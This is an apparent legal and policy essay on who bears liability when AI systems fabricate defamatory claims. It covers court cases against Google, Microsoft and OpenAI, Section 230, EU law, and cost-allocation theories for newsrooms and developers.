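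The publisher's lawyers had also notified Google, complaining by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through its online form, but a search on 10 February still produced largely similar text. The court considered whether a duty to check should arise only after a complaint, but didn't have to decide, since Google had failed to check even after receiving one.

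This was an injunction, an order to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault. Damages generally require intent or negligence. A German newspaper that printed the treasurer's story could therefore face an injunction even if it had taken every care, but it would have a better defence against a claim for damages.

One of the Munich court's reasons applies less well when a newspaper has printed the developer's output. The judges worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the websites behind the overview had never made the accusation. The treasurer, however, can sue the newspaper. A German court could still hold the developer liable, but it would need to rely more on the developer's control of the model than on the victim having nobody else to sue.

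Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that an AI system's statements count as the company's own. He also cites a Hamburg order, which Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* describes as an injunction against false statements by the chatbot Grok on its own X account. This order fits his argument well because xAI's system posted the falsehood publicly itself. But the Hamburg and Munich orders were both provisional, and Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal the Munich decision. A related case from Hamm can go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose view will matter more.

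### The new Product Liability Directive does not cover reputation

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, might seem to offer a simpler route. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without proof of negligence, which Walters failed to provide.

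Someone who has lost only her reputation can't claim under the directive, which covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property that people use only for professional purposes, and data that they use professionally even in part. Only individuals can claim, so the Munich publishing house could not have used it. A newspaper also can't use it to recover what it paid the treasurer, because that loss is purely financial. National defamation law still applies alongside the directive.

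There is a possible exception if the accusation makes the treasurer ill, because personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. She would still have to show that a defect in the AI system caused her illness. The developer would reply that the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and that her complaint is about information. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether a hallucination is bad information or a software malfunction.

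The court decided a similar point about newspapers in 2021, under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product.

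## Platforms that summarise, rewrite or carry the news

Many people read the news through a platform, such as a search engine, a news portal or a phone's notification screen. A platform carries a story when it displays the publisher's words unchanged. It promotes the story when it also chooses to show it to people who didn't ask for it, for instance on a homepage. It generates text when its software writes something new from the story, such as a summary. One page of Google results can include links, a box of top stories and an AI summary.

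A company that carries millions of articles can't check them all, so it seems fair to expect only that it acts on complaints. A company that promotes an article gives it a much larger audience and can be choosy about its suppliers, even though it didn't write the article. When a platform generates text, it may be the only party at fault, since the newspaper it summarised may have got everything right.

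### Dave Fanning and the wrong photograph

Microsoft's news portal, MSN, showed a photograph of Dave Fanning, an Irish DJ and talk-show host, above the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". The man on trial was a different broadcaster, whom a court later acquitted. The story was on the default homepage for hours for anyone in Ireland who used Microsoft's Edge browser, according to *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

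The article came from BNN Breaking, which had millions of readers and a publishing deal with Microsoft. BNN had used a chatbot to paraphrase another site's story. The photograph caused the harm, and it isn't clear whether a person or a program chose it. If a person did, AI mattered mainly because it let BNN publish a story that nobody there had reported.

In January 2024 Fanning asked the Irish High Court for permission to serve proceedings on BNN and Microsoft Corporation, both outside the EU. He also named Microsoft's Irish operating company. His lawyers told the court that the article had disappeared the day after publication, RTÉ reports. They argued that it had wrongly portrayed him as a criminal and a danger to minors, according to the Irish Examiner's *Dave Fanning sues website for using his picture in sex misconduct case*. No outlet appears to have reported a judgment or settlement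 since. BNN has shut down, so Microsoft is the defendant most likely to be able to pay.

Ireland's Defamation Act 2009 provides a defence of innocent publication. To use it, Microsoft would have to prove that it was not the article's author, editor or publisher, that it took reasonable care, and that it had no reason to suspect a libel. A court judging this considers the previous conduct of whoever made the statement, so BNN's record would matter. Microsoft could hardly have read every article, but it could have examined BNN before signing a deal, for instance by asking who its reporters were and how many stories each produced in a day. The *Sun-Times* made a similar mistake when it assumed that King Features had an editorial process. BNN still deserves most of the blame, because it published an accusation of a serious crime beside a photo of the wrong man.

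European Union law offers a second possible defence. A company that stores information for its users isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. This rule, previously in the e-Commerce Directive, is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), search engines generally have similar protection. EU law also forbids governments from making such companies monitor everything they store.

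A platform that promotes content doesn't necessarily lose the protection. In a 2021 copyright case about YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that automatic recommendations alone don't show that a platform knows what is in a particular video. But BNN looks more like a supplier to Microsoft's own news service than like a user uploading a video to YouTube. Fanning could argue that a company that picks its suppliers and puts their work on its homepage is closer to a newspaper than to a host.

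### Apple's alerts under the BBC's name

With Apple's news alerts, the publisher had made no mistake. In December 2024, iPhone software condensed several BBC notifications into one, which included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. In January 2025 another summary announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final. (He did then win it.)

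These summaries appeared beside the BBC's logo, so readers took them for BBC reports. The BBC couldn't have checked them, because the phone wrote them after the BBC had sent its alerts. The usual rule that a publication answers for everything under its name doesn't work here, because it depends on the publication controlling what appears there. The BBC still had to complain to Apple and tell its audience that the story was false. Apple deserves the blame for the error and for presenting its software's words as a news organisation's.

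Apple first proposed to make it clearer when its software had written an alert. Later in January 2025 it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back that September in iOS 26, but only for users who switch them on. Apple warns these users that summarising may change a headline's meaning and advises them to verify the information. Requiring users to opt in is an improvement, but the advice is rather impractical, because a reader who has to open the article to check the alert has gained nothing from the summary.

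### How often assistants get the news wrong

The latest large test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union published with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

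Thirty-one percent of answers had serious problems with sources, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Twenty percent had major problems with accuracy, including hallucinated details and outdated information (EBU, 2025). Since 45 percent of answers had at least one serious problem of any kind, at least 6 percent must have had both. Neither figure is a rate of fabrication, because an answer with no link counts as a sourcing problem and an answer that names a former prime minister as the current one counts as inaccurate.

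Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. The BBC/EBU report warns against comparing the overall result with the BBC's earlier study, which involved only one publisher.

The journalists tested free versions of the assistants in early summer 2025, so the error rates are probably lower now. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study lists errors such as invented sources and links, false claims that a source is unavailable, and syndicated stories credited to the wrong organisation. These errors harm publishers as well as readers, because someone who trusts the BBC may believe an invented claim attributed to it. According to the EBU, 7 percent of people who read news online, and 15 percent of those under 25, were already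 getting some of their news from AI assistants.

### Wolf River and the lawsuit that did not exist

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 its employees searched for the company on Google and found an AI Overview, a summary Google displays above its search results. The overview described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, including hidden fees and high-pressure tactics. The attorney general had not sued Wolf River.

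Google listed four sources for this, and Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which began its lawsuit, goes through each of them. One was the attorney general's April 2022 announcement of a real lawsuit against ten other parties. Another was a local radio station's report on that lawsuit, which didn't mention Wolf River either. The third was a review on Angie's List, a site where customers rate tradespeople. The fourth was a *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees in solar sales, which, according to the complaint, never reported that the attorney general was suing Wolf River.

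The complaint says that Wolf River doesn't appear in the announcement or the radio report, but is less definite about the *Star Tribune*. Google's model may have combined a page that mentioned Wolf River with others about a real lawsuit. A person skimming the four pages might make the same mistake, but would probably notice it when they looked for the company's name in the attorney general's list.

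Later Overviews gave different versions. According to one, the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022 along with other solar companies. Another included it among "solar lending companies", although Wolf River doesn't lend money, and reported that the state had recovered more than $300,000 for consumers. Most people see only one version, so they miss the differences that would have made them suspicious.

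Google also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" to people who typed the company's name. Google says these suggestions reflect real searches. If so, people who read about the imaginary lawsuit and searched for it may have helped lead others to it.

The company says it lost customers. One cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 after reading the accusations on Google, even though the chief executive told the customer they were false. A letter served with the complaint on 14 March put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. By June the company estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

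These totals will be hard to prove. Reaching $24.7 million would take about 165 cancelled contracts at $150,000 each, and the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue because Wolf River didn't have to buy or install the panels. The specific losses in the complaint come to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is still far more than Mark Walters could show against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy considers Wolf River's case considerably stronger than earlier ones, partly because the company doesn't appear to be a public figure.

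Google tried to move the case to federal court, but it had only 30 days to do so after learning how much was at stake. It waited 87 days after receiving the letter. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether Google is liable.

### Section 230 and "information provided by another"

In the United States, a platform's broadest protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". The service can be a search engine, a social network or a newspaper website that carries readers' comments.

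For a platform that only carries text, this protection is stronger than the European rule. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps its protection even if it leaves a libel online after someone complains. If Fanning had been an American suing in an American court, he would probably have lost against Microsoft, because BNN had provided the article.

American courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms when they recommend other people's material. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. Other appeals courts have treated recommendations as an ordinary part of publishing. In March 2026 a Minnesota judge refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok on Section 230 grounds, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's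 Office (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026). But that case concerns features that allegedly exploit young users, so it would be of limited help to someone harmed by the content of a particular article.

The dispute over generated text is about the word "another". Under the law, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A platform can argue that its summary comes entirely from other people's pages and that its software only condenses them, much as a search engine picks out an extract. Critics reply that nobody else wrote the sentence about Wolf River. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have said it doesn't cover text created by generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that such text goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing,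 or digesting content", but the court decided that case without resolving the question.

The closest precedent for the platforms is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found it in an extract that also contained the words "indecency with a child". The extract covered parts of two unrelated cases that appeared one after the other in a list of Texas court decisions. A federal appeals court ruled for Google because the words had come from somebody else's page.

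Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a similar confusion in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing search engine, using ChatGPT, generated new text that mixed up the technologist Jeffery Battle with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The technologist sued for $25 million, but the judge sent the case to private arbitration, so it may never produce a public ruling.

The further a platform moves from other people's words, the weaker its argument should be:

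| What the platform displays | Example | Likely strength of a Section 230 defence |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's article, unchanged | BNN's story, if an American court had heard the case | Strong |
| Extracts from a page, run together | O'Kroley | Succeeded on appeal |
| A new sentence that accurately repeats a source's false claim | A summary of a libellous article | Uncertain |
| A new sentence that mixes up two people | Battle | Weak |
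| A claim that none of the sources makes | Wolf River | Very weak |

Google itself seems to doubt the Section 230 argument. When it asked a Delaware court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's lawsuit, Judge Adams considered three arguments, about damages, publication and actual malice. Section 230 wasn't among them, although it could have ended the case at once if it applied. But Google may be saving the argument for a better case.

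### Two German courts on Google's summaries

In the Munich case about a publisher whom Google's overview had linked to scams, Google also argued that the law should treat it as an ordinary search engine. Under a 2018 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine has to act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine can't investigate every page it links to.

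LG München I found that neither reason applied to the overview. People can navigate the internet with links alone, so the summary is a convenience. Google can also check the summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it came from. The court therefore denied Google the protection that Article 6 of the DSA gives hosts. It added that this protection wouldn't have prevented an injunction anyway, because the DSA lets courts order even a protected host to stop an infringement.

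Four days later, on 1 June 2026, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. A perfume company had complained that Google's AI answers listed cheap imitations when people asked for "scent twins" of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the claim, holding that a reasonably attentive user sees the AI answer as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. The judges reasoned that the answer's content depends on what others have published and that Google has no decisive influence over it.

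The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and the judges had to decide whether Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The imitation perfumes also existed, and other websites had compared them with the brands. In the Munich case, the connections stated in Google's overview appeared on none of the linked pages. A court could reasonably treat Google as a search engine when its summary is faithful to the linked pages, and as an author when the summary contains fabricated claims.

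The judges disagree about control, however. The Munich court stressed that only Google can change the algorithms, while the Berlin court stressed that Google doesn't choose what any particular answer will contain. Both points are correct, but the Munich approach seems better for a false accusation, because the websites that Google summarised can't correct a sentence they didn't write.

The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favours the Berlin approach. It warns that treating every answer as the company's own statement could lead platforms to block too much. It also suggests that the most important part of the Munich ruling may be that Google is expected, after a complaint, to compare the disputed text with its sources even when the error isn't obvious.

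### When the summary cites the newspaper that believed it

If a Minnesota reporter had read Google's Overview in 2024 and written that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, Google would have added the article to its index, and the next Overview could have cited it. Wolf River could then no longer have argued that no source reported such a lawsuit.

This has also happened without AI. In 2008 an American student added to Wikipedia, as a joke, that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers picked up the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source. AI summaries can do the same thing faster, and without a public edit history that shows who added the claim and when.

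The loop makes a claim look much better supported than it is, because a reader who sees three links can't tell whether three newspapers investigated the story independently or copied the same summary. If each independent investigation has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 percent. If all three newspapers copied a summary with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance is still 10 percent.

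It also improves the platform's legal position. In the United States, Google could argue that the false report of a lawsuit now came from another information provider, the newspaper. In Germany, it could say that its summary accurately reported the contents of a linked page. The newspaper would be liable for a libel that Google's software first produced.

The newspaper can break the loop with the least effort, before it prints anything. The reporter should treat the summary as a tip and check it against the court file or the attorney general's announcement. Saving a dated copy of the summary also helps, because Google generates these answers afresh for each search, as LG Berlin II noted, and the same one may not appear again.

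Google could stop the loop even earlier by comparing its summary with the linked pages before displaying it. An accusation of a crime or a lawsuit against a named person or company deserves a stricter check than a recipe does, and Google could leave it out unless a source makes the same claim about the same person or company.

This check no longer works once the newspaper has printed the claim, because the summary now matches a source. Google would need to know that its summary came before the article, and it is better placed than anyone to know this because it can keep records of what its software has displayed. It could at least keep a list of claims it has withdrawn after complaints, and refuse to repeat one if its only source is a newspaper article. It would have to make an exception for official records, or it would miss the story if the attorney general later sued Wolf River.

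The newspaper can help after publication by correcting the article at the same web address instead of deleting it. A correction that states plainly that the attorney general has not sued Wolf River gives the software a true sentence to use. In the Munich case, later overviews similarly told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Wolf River would have to complain to both the newspaper and Google, because either could bring the false claim back after the other had removed it.

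## Should the publisher carry all of it?

A newspaper that prints an AI fabrication has to answer for it in public and will probably have to pay if somebody sues. The developer whose model wrote the false sentence usually does neither. Some people think this is right because the newspaper chose to publish. Others want developers to share the cost, or to pay only if they ignore a complaint.

### The case for the publisher alone

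A newspaper knows what it is about to print and whom it might hurt, and it can decide not to print it. For this reason, AEI, the think tank that welcomed OpenAI's victory over Mark Walters, comes close to making the user solely responsible. The law professor Eugene Volokh sets out a more developed argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*. He calls it perhaps the strongest argument for protecting AI companies from libel claims, but he rejects it.

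On this argument, a chatbot's answer is a starting point for research. The law protects people who report a suspicion about a neighbour to the police, even if they are wrong, because it is the police's job to investigate. By the same reasoning, a chatbot should be free to offer leads, and its users should have to check them.

Volokh replies that many users won't follow up. A patient who reads an invented quotation about a doctor's malpractice will choose another doctor, and enough such patients can ruin a practice. This reply is weaker when the user is a journalist, because following up is a reporter's job. A newspaper normally contacts a person it is about to accuse, which gives that person a chance to answer. This is one of the safeguards that Volokh finds missing from ordinary chatbot use.

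Medicine has a similar idea in the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a drug company can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Volokh asks whether a rule like this should protect companies that supply AI to professionals such as radiologists, according to a review of his work on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. An editor could be such an intermediary. But warning the doctor doesn't excuse a badly made drug, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT to everyone, not just to people trained to check it.

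Suing the newspaper is also legally simpler, because claims over republished AI output fit traditional defamation law more naturally than claims against developers do (Dallas Bar Association, 2026). That is a good reason for a victim to start with the newspaper, but it doesn't show that the newspaper should bear the whole cost.

### Liability only after a complaint

A developer can't predict that its model will accuse a particular treasurer of theft, but it can find out from her complaint. Volokh (2023) argues in *Large Libel Models* that a company may meet even the demanding "actual malice" standard if it is notified of a specific fabrication and refuses to act.

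In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh explains how a company could respond when someone reports a false claim about them. The victim points out, for example, that a quotation doesn't appear in the article the chatbot cites. The company confirms this and adds the claim to a list. A separate program then checks the model's answers against the list and blocks any matches, so nobody has to retrain the model. The program would block some harmless sentences and miss some reworded accusations, but Volokh asks only for reasonable steps. He points out that a bookshop, too, can be liable for selling a book once it knows the book contains a libel.

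In the other half of his proposal, Volokh would also let private people, who can often sue for negligence, claim that the developer designed its product carelessly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests that software could recheck any accusation before displaying it. If developers could not verify quotations, their chatbots could stop using quotation marks outside fiction. Volokh found in 2023 that most of the quotations in many of his tests were wrong. The best models now copy much more accurately, so verifying quotations looks like the better option.

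The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank in Florida, would let a developer keep its protection from liability under Section 230 unless it had received adequate notice and failed to act within a reasonable time. The victim would also have to show concrete harm. If the user had asked for an invented scandal, the institute would release the developer from liability altogether.

This would be predictable for developers, but it works badly for fabrications in print. The notice must identify the exact prompt and output, but the treasurer has seen only a newspaper article. The reporter may still have the conversation but may not want to share it. The first printed accusation also comes before any complaint, so the newspaper would usually still pay for everything.

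### Sharing the cost from the start

Under shared responsibility, the developer would owe the treasurer reasonable care before anyone complained. A second Jotwell review describes one version, proposed by a legal scholar named Brown, that would apply product liability to AI-generated defamation. The best argument for sharing responsibility is that newspapers can't repair the model. An editor can catch an invented quotation in one article, but the developer can make such inventions rarer for every newsroom that uses its model.

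Even if the parties share responsibility, a court could let the treasurer collect the full amount from either one and leave them to divide it between themselves. She then wouldn't lose out if the newspaper went bankrupt.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some people, including Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), doubt that anyone can fairly take responsibility for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because users don't expect candles to explode.

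With a machine that learns, neither side may have enough control. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias sees a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

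The invented Shambaugh quotations resemble the lift's mistake in that nobody at OpenAI chose them and Edwards hadn't asked for them. But they misled readers only because Ars Technica published them. Ars Technica had all the control that Matthias requires, since its staff could have found out that the quotations were false and left them out.

Matthias considers this solution in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the machine is meant for places without experts, and nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every result. A newsroom differs on both points. It has editors, and checking a quotation takes much less work than finding a good one in a 200-page report, so a chatbot can save time even if somebody checks every quotation it supplies.

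Matthias also considers machines that people can't afford to supervise, and argues that society needs some of them anyway, for tasks such as traffic control. It is hard to argue that society needs 52 business articles a day from one reporter at Quartz. A publisher that produces more than it can check has created the gap itself and should not escape responsibility by citing it.

Developers have less of an excuse than the lift's manufacturer too. A chatbot's underlying model usually stays the same between updates, so the developer can test what its customers will use. Matthias dismisses statistics because knowing that 97 percent of lifts work well doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. He is right about that, which is why OpenAI can't answer for a particular false sentence. But a developer can measure how often its model invents quotations, and can reasonably be held responsible for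 deciding to release it anyway.

The responsibility gap mostly disappears when a newsroom chose the tool and could check the result. Some philosophers argue that harm from AI typically has too many responsible parties, not too few, and that describes newspapers better than the idea of a gap does.

### Is the journalist a moral crumple zone?

The opposite danger is that everyone blames the nearest person for an automated system's failure, even if that person had limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because the person protects the system's reputation by taking the blame.

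One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. No instrument in the control room showed the level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about a troublesome pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but newspaper headlines blamed "human error" and largely left out the rest.

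Edwards doesn't fit this description well. His equivalent of the missing instrument was a public web page that he could have opened at any time, and he had chosen the tool himself. Vandermeersch fits even less, since he knew for months that some of his quotations were wrong.

A junior reporter would be a better fit if their employer supplies a tool that doesn't show its sources, demands dozens of articles a day and puts the reporter's name on all of them. If one contains an invented quotation, the reporter is the obvious person to blame but had very little chance of preventing it. The publisher can't use the same defence, because it chose the tool and set the quota. In a newsroom, the crumple zone may therefore protect management as much as the software.

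Rules that require human review could create more jobs like this. A European publisher needs a reviewer if it wants to leave AI-written articles unlabelled. If the reviewer gets nine minutes for each article, they can't do much except take the blame. Elish mentions the term "liability sponge" for people in this position. To avoid putting a reviewer in that position, a publisher has to give them enough time and the authority to hold an article back.

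### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed a theory of accidents that depends less on blame. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, begins with the usual American test for negligence, which finds a defendant careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A court therefore has to estimate all three numbers.

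They propose that courts instead look for the party "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on it (English original, quoted by Pardolesi and Tassone in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*). That party, the cheapest cost avoider, pays for the accident whether or not it was careless, and can then decide for itself which precautions are worthwhile. One way to identify it is to imagine that somebody else had to bear the cost of all the accidents, and ask whom that person would find it most worthwhile to bribe to behave differently.

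The newsroom is clearly best placed to assess and reduce the risk that a particular quotation is false, because it knows what the article is about and can readily check the source. The developer is best placed to assess and reduce the rate at which its model invents quotations. Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledge that the party who knows most may not be the party best able to act, and that a court then has to weigh their respective advantages.

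They also imagine a product that makes one user in a million lose a leg. A warning hardly helps, because users can't tell whether they are the one at risk. It would help much more if the manufacturer also supplied a test that identified the people at risk. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a similarly unhelpful warning. A link from each quotation to the matching passage would serve as the test, and a newsroom that ignored it would have little ground for complaint.

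Journalists are still better placed than the people in this example, because they can respond to a general warning by checking every quotation. The people they write about, such as the treasurer, can't do that. They are in the position of a passer-by who is hit by a rock thrown up by a lawnmower. Calabresi and Hirschoff argue that the manufacturer should not be protected from the passer-by's claim just because it told customers not to use the mower among rocks.

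### An invented example with two precautions

In the invented example above, an article has ten quotations, 3 percent of them fabricated on average, and checking all ten instead of three cuts the chance of printing a fabrication from 20 percent to 3 percent. We can also assume, for illustration, that the extra checks cost $40, roughly an hour of an editor's time, and that each article with a fabrication does $2,000 of harm on average. Full checking then prevents an average of $340 of harm per article (17 percent of $2,000) for $40.

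Now suppose the developer can halve the fabrication rate to 1.5 percent. The table shows the expected harm from each article plus the extra cost of checking, but not the cost of the developer's change.

| What the editors check | If 3% of quotations are fabricated | If 1.5% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the ten | $399 | $209 |
| All ten | $99 | $70 |

Across a million articles, the developer's change saves about $190 million if editors check three quotations in each article, and about $29 million if they check all ten. The change might cost $10 million, which is far too much to spend on one article but comes to $10 per article across a million. Calabresi and Hirschoff make the same point about a $100 safety device that prevents ten accidents and so costs only $10 per accident.

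Full checking is also still worthwhile after the developer's change, when it prevents about $179 of harm for $40. Anyone who had to bear all the harm would pay the editors to check fully and the developer to make its change. Looking for a single cheapest cost avoider makes most sense when one party's precaution is enough, as when two ships are about to collide and only one has to turn. Here each precaution leaves some fabrications that the other can stop.

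The newspaper's duty to check need not cancel the developer's duty to improve its model, or vice versa. Calabresi and Hirschoff illustrate the risk of letting one duty cancel the other with a $100 accident that one party could prevent for $5 and the victim could prevent for $50. If a careless victim can't claim anything, the first party may do nothing and rely on the victim to prevent the accident, at $45 more than necessary. A developer that could leave everything to newsrooms would have the same reason to skip a cheap fix to its model.

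Some harm will remain even if both sides take reasonable care. The law has traditionally made one side bear all of it, but Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that dividing it may be better.

The newspaper's duty could eventually become less important. On these figures, the extra checks cost more than they save once the model invents fewer than about one quotation in 300. The best models may already do better than that when they copy from a document in the prompt, but in that case a program can check the quotations for almost nothing, so there is no reason to stop checking.

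### What the sums leave out

The average harm would be $2,000 even if one printed fabrication in 100 did $200,000 of harm and the other 99 did none. In that case, an editor should spend most of the checking time on quotations that accuse somebody, and much less on a novelist's supposed views about gardening.

The sums also leave out who pays. The newspaper spends the $40, but the person it misquotes bears much of the $2,000. Calabresi didn't treat efficiency as the only goal. Pardolesi and Tassone explain that he also counted the costs of spreading losses and running the legal system. A rule that prevents $29 million in harm but produces $50 million in lawyers' fees costs more than it saves, unless someone finds a cheaper way to enforce it.

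The figures don't measure blame. A party can be the cheapest cost avoider without having done anything wrong, and someone who lies to a newspaper has still done wrong even if the newspaper could have stopped him for $40. The figures also leave out the value of a public apology to a reader who believed the story.

Finally, editors may check less once the model improves. If the developer halves the fabrication rate and the editors respond by checking three quotations instead of ten, the total rises from $99 to $209 per article, and more than three times as many articles contain fabrications. The developer can't prevent this by itself, so the publisher's duty must remain in place even as the software improves.

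### Would developer liability make AI less useful?

Volokh takes seriously the objection to holding AI companies liable. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he expects nervous companies to limit what their models say about named people, including true things. Juries might struggle to tell a feasible safety measure from an impossible one. A large developer could pay for lawyers and insurance, but a small competitor might stay out of the market.

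A newspaper can also take extra care over a story about a private person, because that person has to prove only negligence. Volokh doubts that a model can reliably tell private people from public figures, so a cautious developer might weaken its model's answers about senators too. That would hurt journalists, who use these tools partly to find out about powerful people.

The objection is strongest against a general duty to avoid false statements and much weaker against a duty to verify quotations, because a developer can verify quotations without suppressing anything true. If a chatbot can't find the words in a source, it can paraphrase and say so. This might make it more useful to reporters.

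American developers can also appeal to the First Amendment. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the amendment probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, but the exception for defamation still applies. A developer that wants the same freedom as *The New York Times* can hardly object to the same kind of liability. According to the Jotwell review, too little liability is the more reasonable fear, because legislators and courts have become so willing to protect technology companies.

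### Would sharing the blame make editors careless?

An editor who expects OpenAI to pay part of the damages has less reason to check, and how much less depends on how the damages are split. In the invented example, full checking costs $40 and prevents $340 of harm, so the newspaper saves money by checking as long as it bears at least 12 percent of that harm. If it bore 80 percent, spending the $40 would still save it $272 in damages.

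A bigger problem is that newspapers rarely pay for fabrications that nobody notices. If the newspaper bears only a twentieth of the harm, full checking costs it $40 and saves it $17, so a purely self-interested publisher wouldn't do it, even if the law made the publisher solely responsible. Detecting more fabrications would therefore do more to make editors careful than shielding developers from lawsuits.

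A publisher can share the financial cost of an AI fabrication without reducing its responsibility to the public. A newspaper that prints an invented quotation may recover some of its costs from the developer, but it still owes its readers a full correction and apology.

### What about publishers who can't afford it?

The retired American judge Browning (2026) reports in *Libel by Chatbot* that the United States has lost two thirds of its newspaper journalism jobs in two decades. If full checking costs $40 per article, a small paper that publishes 30 articles a week would spend $62,400 a year on it, which might be the cost of employing a reporter.

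That is a serious expense, but it should be weighed against what the paper saves by using AI. If a chatbot saves an hour's work on each article and the check takes an hour, the paper is no worse off. If it can't afford the check, it can't really afford the chatbot either, at least for articles with quotations, though it could still use the chatbot to suggest headlines.

There are fairer ways to help small papers than letting them print unchecked quotations. A supplier could check quotations once for all its clients, and developers could include verification in the basic version of their tools instead of reserving it for large customers. A small paper's lack of money might reduce the damages or the blame, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the treasurer's reputation.

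### Four practical measures

Newsrooms and developers could adopt several measures without waiting for a court to settle who owes what. They place the burden on different people.

| Measure | Who does the work or pays | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source link for every quotation | Writers; developers if the tool adds the links | Works before publication | Can't cover an unrecorded conversation |
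| A channel for corrections | Developers; newspapers that pass on the details | Stops the same falsehood from returning | Usually starts after the first harm |
| A contractual indemnity | Whoever promises to pay | Compensates a newspaper for its losses | Depends on bargaining power |
| A published record of checks | Publishers | Lets outsiders compare newsrooms | A careless publisher can make it up |

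Source links should come first. A writer who has just copied a quotation can save the link in seconds, but an editor may need several minutes to find it again. If the *Sun-Times* had required links, it would also have discovered that its invented books had no sources.

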